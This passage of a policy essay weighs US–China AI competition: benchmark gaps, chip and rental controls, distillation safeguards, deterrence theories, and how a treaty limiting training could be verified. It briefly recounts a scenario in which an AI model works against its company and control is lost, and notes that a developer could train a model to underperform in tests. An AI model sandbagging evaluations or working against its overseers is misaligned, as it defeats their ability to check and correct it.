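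| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting a program in another language, unpublished (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimate) |

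The models are close on well-known tests where both score highly, but far apart on harder or unpublished ones. A developer can tune its model for a public test, and the model's training data may include the questions. An average across mostly public tests will therefore make a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is.

CAISI combines its tests with a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. On its scale, a model's chance of solving a task is:

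p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving. This method treats ability as a single quantity, although the gap in the table depends heavily on the subject. CAISI gives five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting would give a different lag.

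CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. But CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the US to be ahead, and outsiders can't rerun its unpublished tests.

### Measurements since the summer

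Recent rankings give conflicting results. In October, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the US lead on LiveBench, a public set of tests, had fallen to 3 percent, from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Lea thought this raised doubts about whether the export controls were useful.

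In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an 18-point gap on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. In August the gap was three points, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so these scores don't show that the gap grew sixfold.

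Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is close to Epoch's long-run average and is probably the best recent figure, though it comes second-hand. Tom's Hardware's own figure of up to nine months is a forecast of how the new restrictions might affect the gap. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

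### Chips and computing power

The two countries' computing power is hard to compare because laboratories rarely disclose how many chips they use, and a count of chips in China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Estimates for individual training runs are more informative. Epoch tentatively estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, about 25 times as many as the largest known Chinese run.

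But 25 times the computing power yields less than 25 times the ability. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. xAI's Grok 4 took about 125 times as many and scored less than 6 points higher on Epoch's index, a gap equal to roughly five months of progress. This helps explain how a country with far less computing power can be only months behind, though xAI may also have used its chips less efficiently than others.

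The same version of R1 scored almost exactly the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older and took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek used about an eighth of that computing power. At the 2012–2023 rate of algorithmic progress, three months would cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 1.3. Better engineering, distillation or an error in the estimate for Claude could explain the rest. Epoch considers that estimate less certain than the one for R1.

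China's domestic chips are well behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's new Rubin chip does about 17 times as much low-precision arithmetic as the Ascend and reads its memory about five times as fast. Huawei could partly compensate by linking more chips together, if it could make enough of them.

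Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory is still what limits Chinese AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of China's power, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Qian adds that the chip shortage leaves scientists at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas.

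Foreign chips have filled part of the gap. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Kimi K3, the model that brought China closest to the frontier in July 2026, was therefore partly a product of the rental market that BIS restricted in November. Its performance is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories could do if the controls worked as intended.

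### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.AI still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but this person thought the new limits on rented chips could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

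The new chip rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. The safeguards are a more plausible cause, since Anthropic had strengthened its own by mid-October. The model's size may also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released three days before the Reuters report.

Most of the effect on Moonshot is still to come. The company has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a person familiar with its operations, Moonshot expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, a loss that chips available in China couldn't make up for. Kimi K4 would then arrive in about mid-2027.

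That forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the November rule allows small rentals without a licence, and BIS could license larger ones. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). The company had reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

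Longer gaps between releases would increase Moonshot's lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose each model is six months behind the frontier when it comes out. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows to 12 months just before the next release and averages nine. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12. China's overall lag would grow less if Alibaba or DeepSeek released a strong model in between.

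According to the same report, Moonshot has also had trouble collecting training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and has begun distilling Google's and Meta's instead. Moonshot denies having used distillation to improve Kimi K3. If the report is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards have partly shifted the distillation to Google's and Meta's models, and the delay they cause will last only while those models are less useful for distillation, unless Google and Meta strengthen their own defences.

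All of this comes from people Reuters doesn't name, and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Insiders might blame American restrictions for delays with other causes, and AI companies often miss their own deadlines. The rental market offers some independent support. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, in the weeks after the end of October. This suggests that Chinese companies were renting less, though it doesn't show that their models will be late.

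### Three explanations for a steady gap

The simplest explanation is that chip controls take effect with a delay. Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before each new rule and rented others abroad, and a chip remains useful for several generations of models. If this is right, the gap should have stayed fairly steady at first and should grow as the old chips age and the rentals end. Moonshot's warnings fit this explanation.

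Another possibility is that the controls pushed Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently and switch to domestic chips. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware. If efficiency and domestic chips explain China's progress, the gap should stay about the same even after the rental market closes. However, the study shows only an association between the controls and the shift in research, and Moonshot reportedly cannot replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, which counts against this explanation, at least for now.

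Or distillation may have made up for the missing chips. Each American advance gives Chinese companies a better model to learn from, so a company can stay only a few months behind for as long as it has access. If so, the gap should grow when American companies block distillation, even for Chinese companies with enough chips, and Chinese models should be weakest in skills that are hard to copy through distillation.

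The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks. That would make sense if American models refuse to give a distiller the hacking examples it needs. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less on cyber tasks than it did overall, and this explanation would lead us to expect the opposite.

| Explanation | What should happen now |
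|---|---|
| Controls work with a delay | The gap grows, most at companies that rented chips abroad |
| Controls encouraged efficiency and domestic chips | The gap stays about the same, and more models come from Huawei chips |
| Distillation made up for missing chips | The gap grows at companies that relied on American models, even if they have chips |

All three explanations fit a steady gap up to the autumn of 2026, and each could be partly right. They may also reinforce each other. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages of training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. Distillation saves the most work in those stages, so a company that can no longer distil needs more chips just as they become harder to rent.

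If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the chip rule or Anthropic's stronger safeguards against distillation caused it, because Anthropic announced the safeguards only five weeks before the rule took effect. It would help to compare Moonshot, which depends on foreign chips, with DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's. If Moonshot falls behind DeepSeek, the chip rule probably matters most. If both slow equally, the safeguards are the likelier cause. The Information reports that DeepSeek, too, is struggling with them.

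### What would have happened without the controls?

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had without them, but tests can measure only the actual lag. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the controls have slowed China by five months if the lag would otherwise have been two months, and have had no effect if it would have been seven months anyway.

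China might have trailed even with all the chips it wanted. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that salaries at Chinese laboratories are around an eighth of those at American ones. These differences are partly linked to the controls, since a shortage of chips makes a laboratory less attractive to researchers and perhaps to investors.

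The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the frontier rises by 7 points a year, a seven-month lag is about 4 points, but if it rises by 14 points a year, the same lag is about 8. A follower must accelerate to keep a constant lag behind an accelerating leader, so a steady lag doesn't mean that Chinese progress was slow.

Each control may appear weak on its own because a company has several ways to reach a given level of ability. In Commey's model, the rates for separate routes add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. Suppose a Chinese company could match an American model by training on chips in China, training on rented chips abroad or distilling, each at a rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait would be eight months, and closing one route would lengthen it to a year.

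| Routes open | Average wait |
|---|---|
| All three | 8 months |
| Two | 12 months |
| One | 24 months |

Closing the first route adds four months, and closing the second adds another 12. The model assumes the routes are independent, which is only roughly true because a distiller also needs chips to train a student model. But it shows why chip controls could have had little visible effect while rental and distillation were both available, and why restricting both at about the same time might have a much larger effect.

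### What the controls have cost

Nvidia suffered the most visible loss. It first estimated a $5.5 billion charge for its unsold H20 chips, according to National Law Review. It eventually wrote off $4.5 billion, about 4 percent of the data-centre revenue it reported for its latest quarter. Nvidia has also lost later sales in China, though strong demand elsewhere probably limits the damage.

Data centres in Southeast Asia are also worse off, because they now have spare capacity. GSMinfo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its partners to stop supplying servers to up to four countries in the region, which would also affect local companies with no link to China.

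A faster switch to Chinese chips could hurt the US more in the long run. Once DeepSeek has adapted its software to Huawei's chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia's, and other Chinese companies can reuse the work because Huawei's platform is open source. But Beijing was already pressing companies to buy domestic chips, so the controls probably sped up the switch rather than caused all of it. Huawei also can't take much of Nvidia's business outside China until it makes better chips and more of them.

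The loss of markets for American models is the hardest cost to attribute. According to National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times, and about 40 percent of new adapted models on Hugging Face are based on them. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have used Qwen in national AI projects. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies also work with Chinese models, although American patents rarely mention them.

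Price explains some of this popularity. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across the seven tests, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The US government's June order to Anthropic probably also made downloadable models more attractive abroad.

Market share doesn't necessarily bring Chinese companies much money. Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, and Lea expects the Chinese AI industry to remain unprofitable until possibly 2030 because of a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. American companies have therefore lost more users than revenue so far. They could lose more revenue later if foreign developers build their products around Chinese models and find it expensive to switch.

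## Do secrecy and controls make the rivalry safer or more dangerous?

Slowing Chinese AI doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. A longer American lead could give laboratories time to make powerful models safe, or it could push China to take bigger risks to catch up. Secrecy could also make it harder for each government to check that the other is keeping an agreement.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

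Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the argument for a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024):

1. A laboratory close to building very powerful AI will need time to make it safe.
2. It can afford that time only if its rivals are well behind.
3. Rivals will stay behind only if they can't copy its models and methods or get enough chips.
4. Strong security and chip controls therefore make a disaster less likely.

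He thought a lead of a year or two would leave far more room for safety work than a lead of a month or two.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, illustrates this argument but isn't evidence for it. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model. Months later, the American company finds signs that a newer model is working against it, while its Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one ending, the company presses on because of the competitor and loses control of its AI. In the other, it uses its remaining lead to build a safer model.

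The best objection is that a leader might not use its lead to slow down. Anthropic has committed to delay its best models while it is clearly ahead, but the commitment lapses once the company thinks its lead is no longer significant. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. OpenAI's partial training pause after its models' break-ins lasted two weeks, and even a complete stop of that length would use only about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. These cases show that laboratories will stop briefly after a serious incident, but not that they will slow down for months because they are ahead.

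Several American companies also share the lead over China. If one pauses, another can overtake it within weeks, however far behind the Chinese companies are. Controls on China therefore don't give any one American company much time to pause.

A supporter could reasonably reply that a national lead lets the United States slow all its laboratories by law without falling behind. But the current government treats the lead as something to keep. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

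The US lead in AI may have made diplomacy with China easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. Applied to AI, the argument is that China can't tell whether American secrecy and chip controls are meant to prevent misuse or to secure permanent dominance. Wrongly assuming that the aim is to prevent misuse would do China great harm, so it prepares for an American bid for dominance and speeds up its own AI development, which frightens Washington in turn.

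*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why AI could make this dilemma especially severe. Governments can count planes and missiles but can't easily count AI capability, and tests of it are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both expect to win a war. A government might also fear that a rival's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear could make a government quick to strike in a crisis.

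The best objection is that not all protection looks threatening. In his classic 1978 analysis, Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much weaker when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Chip controls should therefore provoke a stronger reaction than better security for model weights, because they deliberately limit what Chinese companies can build, while weight security only denies China the chance to steal the models. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule on rented chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

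But very strong security can hide what a laboratory is doing. If a company kept its best model in a sealed building and used it only for research, Chinese officials would have no product to test and might assume the worst. They could cite American documents in support. In 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at most mental work.

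So far China's main response to the chip controls has been to make more of its own chips. Chinese commentators agree that further curbs will only push companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Making more chips at home reduces American leverage, but it isn't reckless in itself. It would be better evidence of a dangerous spiral if Beijing pooled its laboratories' chips in one secret project or dropped safety rules to save time.

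### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others.
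2. Its rivals would rather sabotage its project than let that happen, and they have the means.
3. Each state knows this, so none tries to build superintelligence alone.

The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies openly, and finally bomb data centres.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a project close to superintelligence may look like any other large data centre. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months. And a state would have to attack before its rival had done anything to it, based on a guess about what the rival's AI would soon be able to do. Supporters can reply that a government may hold back even if it thinks an attack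 is likely rather than certain.

Very strong security also creates a problem. The draft SL5 standard is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft, so a laboratory that met it would be safe from most of the less drastic attacks that MAIM relies on. An example with invented figures shows why this could be good at first and bad later. Suppose a rival would suffer a loss of 100 if the laboratory's project gave its owner dominance. Covert sabotage brings the rival a loss of 6. It stops the project 50 percent of the time under ordinary security, but only 10 percent of the time under very strong security. A missile strike brings the rival a loss of 30, mostly through retaliation, and works 90 percent of the time at either level of security. The table shows the rival's best choice.

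| Chance that the project leads to dominance | Ordinary security | Very strong security |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Covert sabotage | No attack |
| 50% | Covert sabotage | Missile strike |

Strong security prevents the small attack while the project looks unlikely to succeed, but once success looks close, it leaves the rival with only the large attack as an option. A government that wanted both SL5 and peace would then need another way to reassure its rival, such as inspections.

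Hatz notes that Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to secure their weights, to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. The two aims are compatible if the security stops terrorists and criminals but not the most capable states. American policy is moving towards stopping those states too. Hatz also describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues for the reverse kind of deterrence, in which states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. This proposal fits much better with strong security, but it wouldn't stop a state from building dangerous AI.

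### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for racing are also reasons to cooperate. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and both governments know it, the side that is behind has a strong reason to attack before its rival builds superintelligence. Both sides also have reason to hurry, which makes them more likely to lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman add that the winner could become powerful enough to undermine democracy at home. They conclude that the two countries would be better off cooperating on restraint.

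They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers joint restraint to winning alone and races only because it expects the other to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Whether the two countries face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous winning is. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, a race between them is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Racing alone is worth 6 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in war or loss of control. If the chance of disaster is one in two, racing alone is worth 3 on average, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint. This is a trust dilemma, and a government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the chance is one in six,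 racing alone is worth 5, and this is a prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster falls below one in three.

The best objection is that leaders may not think the danger is nearly that high. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA, and has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". A president who sees little danger will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the risk of war doesn't depend on what he thinks of AI. If Beijing believes it is about to lose everything, it may attack even if American AI is perfectly safe. But this reply assumes that Beijing believes superintelligence is possible and would be decisive.

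### Is there a race at all?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence is largely an American story with little support in Chinese policy, but that it could become true if American leaders act on it. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race.

China's chip purchases are some of the best evidence for this view. A government trying to reach superintelligence first would want as many powerful chips as possible, but China bought few or none of the H200s Washington had agreed to license. Chinese companies also publish most of their models and pursue wide adoption. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in July. But a country preparing for a longer contest might do all of this too, and could refuse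 American chips to strengthen its own chip makers.

Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to mount an all-out effort once it understood how powerful AI would become. Some of China's leading companies already say they want to build AI that powerful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AI as capable as people, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI that lets it make decisions faster than its enemies.

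The two sides are partly arguing about different things. American and Chinese companies clearly compete to build better models, and both countries' militaries want to use them. There is much less evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first. The existing competition is enough to justify protecting weights from theft, because a stolen model is useful to a competitor or a spy agency whether or not such a programme exists. People who want American laboratories to skip precautions need to show that it does.

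### What the two governments have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations says the trade board set up after the same visit seems to leave out AI, advanced chips and export controls. Officials discussed distillation at the Chengdu talks in July. In September they held the first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

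On 25 September, after talks in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "communication channel for AI incidents" and to continue the dialogue in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The published wording doesn't define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash, and who would answer the line at each end. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by mistake. An American official could call Beijing and say nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing would want proof, such as the agents' records, but those could reveal how the model works. A call about a stolen model would be even more awkward, because the caller would suspect the other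 government of the theft.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington released the rule on rented chips. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Beijing's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither such an exchange nor the two results that American officials announced the day after the meeting.

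| Result | Who announced it | Written commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and AI dialogue (September) | Both governments | Yes, without details |
| More coordination to keep AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account | A call to act, not a commitment |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | None published |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, at a press conference | None published |

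Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent first said the military understanding was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version would let AI make smaller decisions alone. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would go further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

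The friendly meetings haven't stopped the dispute over chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

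Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The history of nuclear weapons suggests one reason. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If AI is similar, an American lead may make China less willing to sign a treaty, even if it makes the United States more willing to negotiate one.

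### What an agreement would have to verify

Verification could matter more than how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. The table uses the invented payoffs from the discussion of *The Manhattan Trap* and assumes that if one side cheats, the other may notice in time and start racing too, which leaves both with a payoff of 1. It shows how confident a government must be that the other side will hold back before it should hold back itself.

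| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If racing alone ends in disaster one time in two | If it does so one time in six |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Never worth holding back |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 7% | 8% |

With good verification, even a government that sees little danger in racing has a reason to hold back.

An agreement to limit training would need to establish how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10^26 operations per model, 100,000 Nvidia H100s would take about a month to reach it, and 10,000 would take nearly ten months. This assumes that each chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The larger cluster would draw about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but the smaller one would draw about 13 megawatts and could pass for a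 factory.

Inspectors could also check what declared chips have been doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the weights they are training but doesn't reveal them. The owner would later show inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat a small part of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's chips, checking 300 chips at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run.

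Using a chip register to verify an agreement works only for the chips it lists, so smuggling makes verification harder. Export controls can help, because they require suppliers to record where chips go and, increasingly, who uses them. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, which American officials can't count without Beijing's cooperation.

Secret methods are a bigger obstacle to limits on computing power. A laboratory that had secretly halved the computing power it needed could stay within the limit and still train a model that the other side thought the limit prevented. Inspectors could set a better limit if they knew the method, but telling them might reveal it to the other side. Hatz describes a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required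 close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Testing finished models would avoid part of this problem, since inspectors can measure what a model does without learning how its developer trained it. A developer could still hide its best model or train it to perform badly in tests.

Secure weights would make an agreement easier to keep. A laboratory that agrees not to release a dangerous model can't keep that promise if someone steals the weights, and a government will hesitate to pause if spies can use the pause to catch up. Some of the hardware in the SL5 draft could also help inspectors. A chip that runs only approved code could keep a record of that code, and a device that limits outgoing data could show that nobody had copied the weights over the network.

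However, the draft's vetting and access rules would make it very hard for a Chinese inspector to enter an American SL5 site. Laboratories could prepare for inspections by building a separate room where inspectors from both countries could check records on equipment they both trust. They could also start saving fingerprints before any agreement exists, because inspectors can't check past training that left no record.
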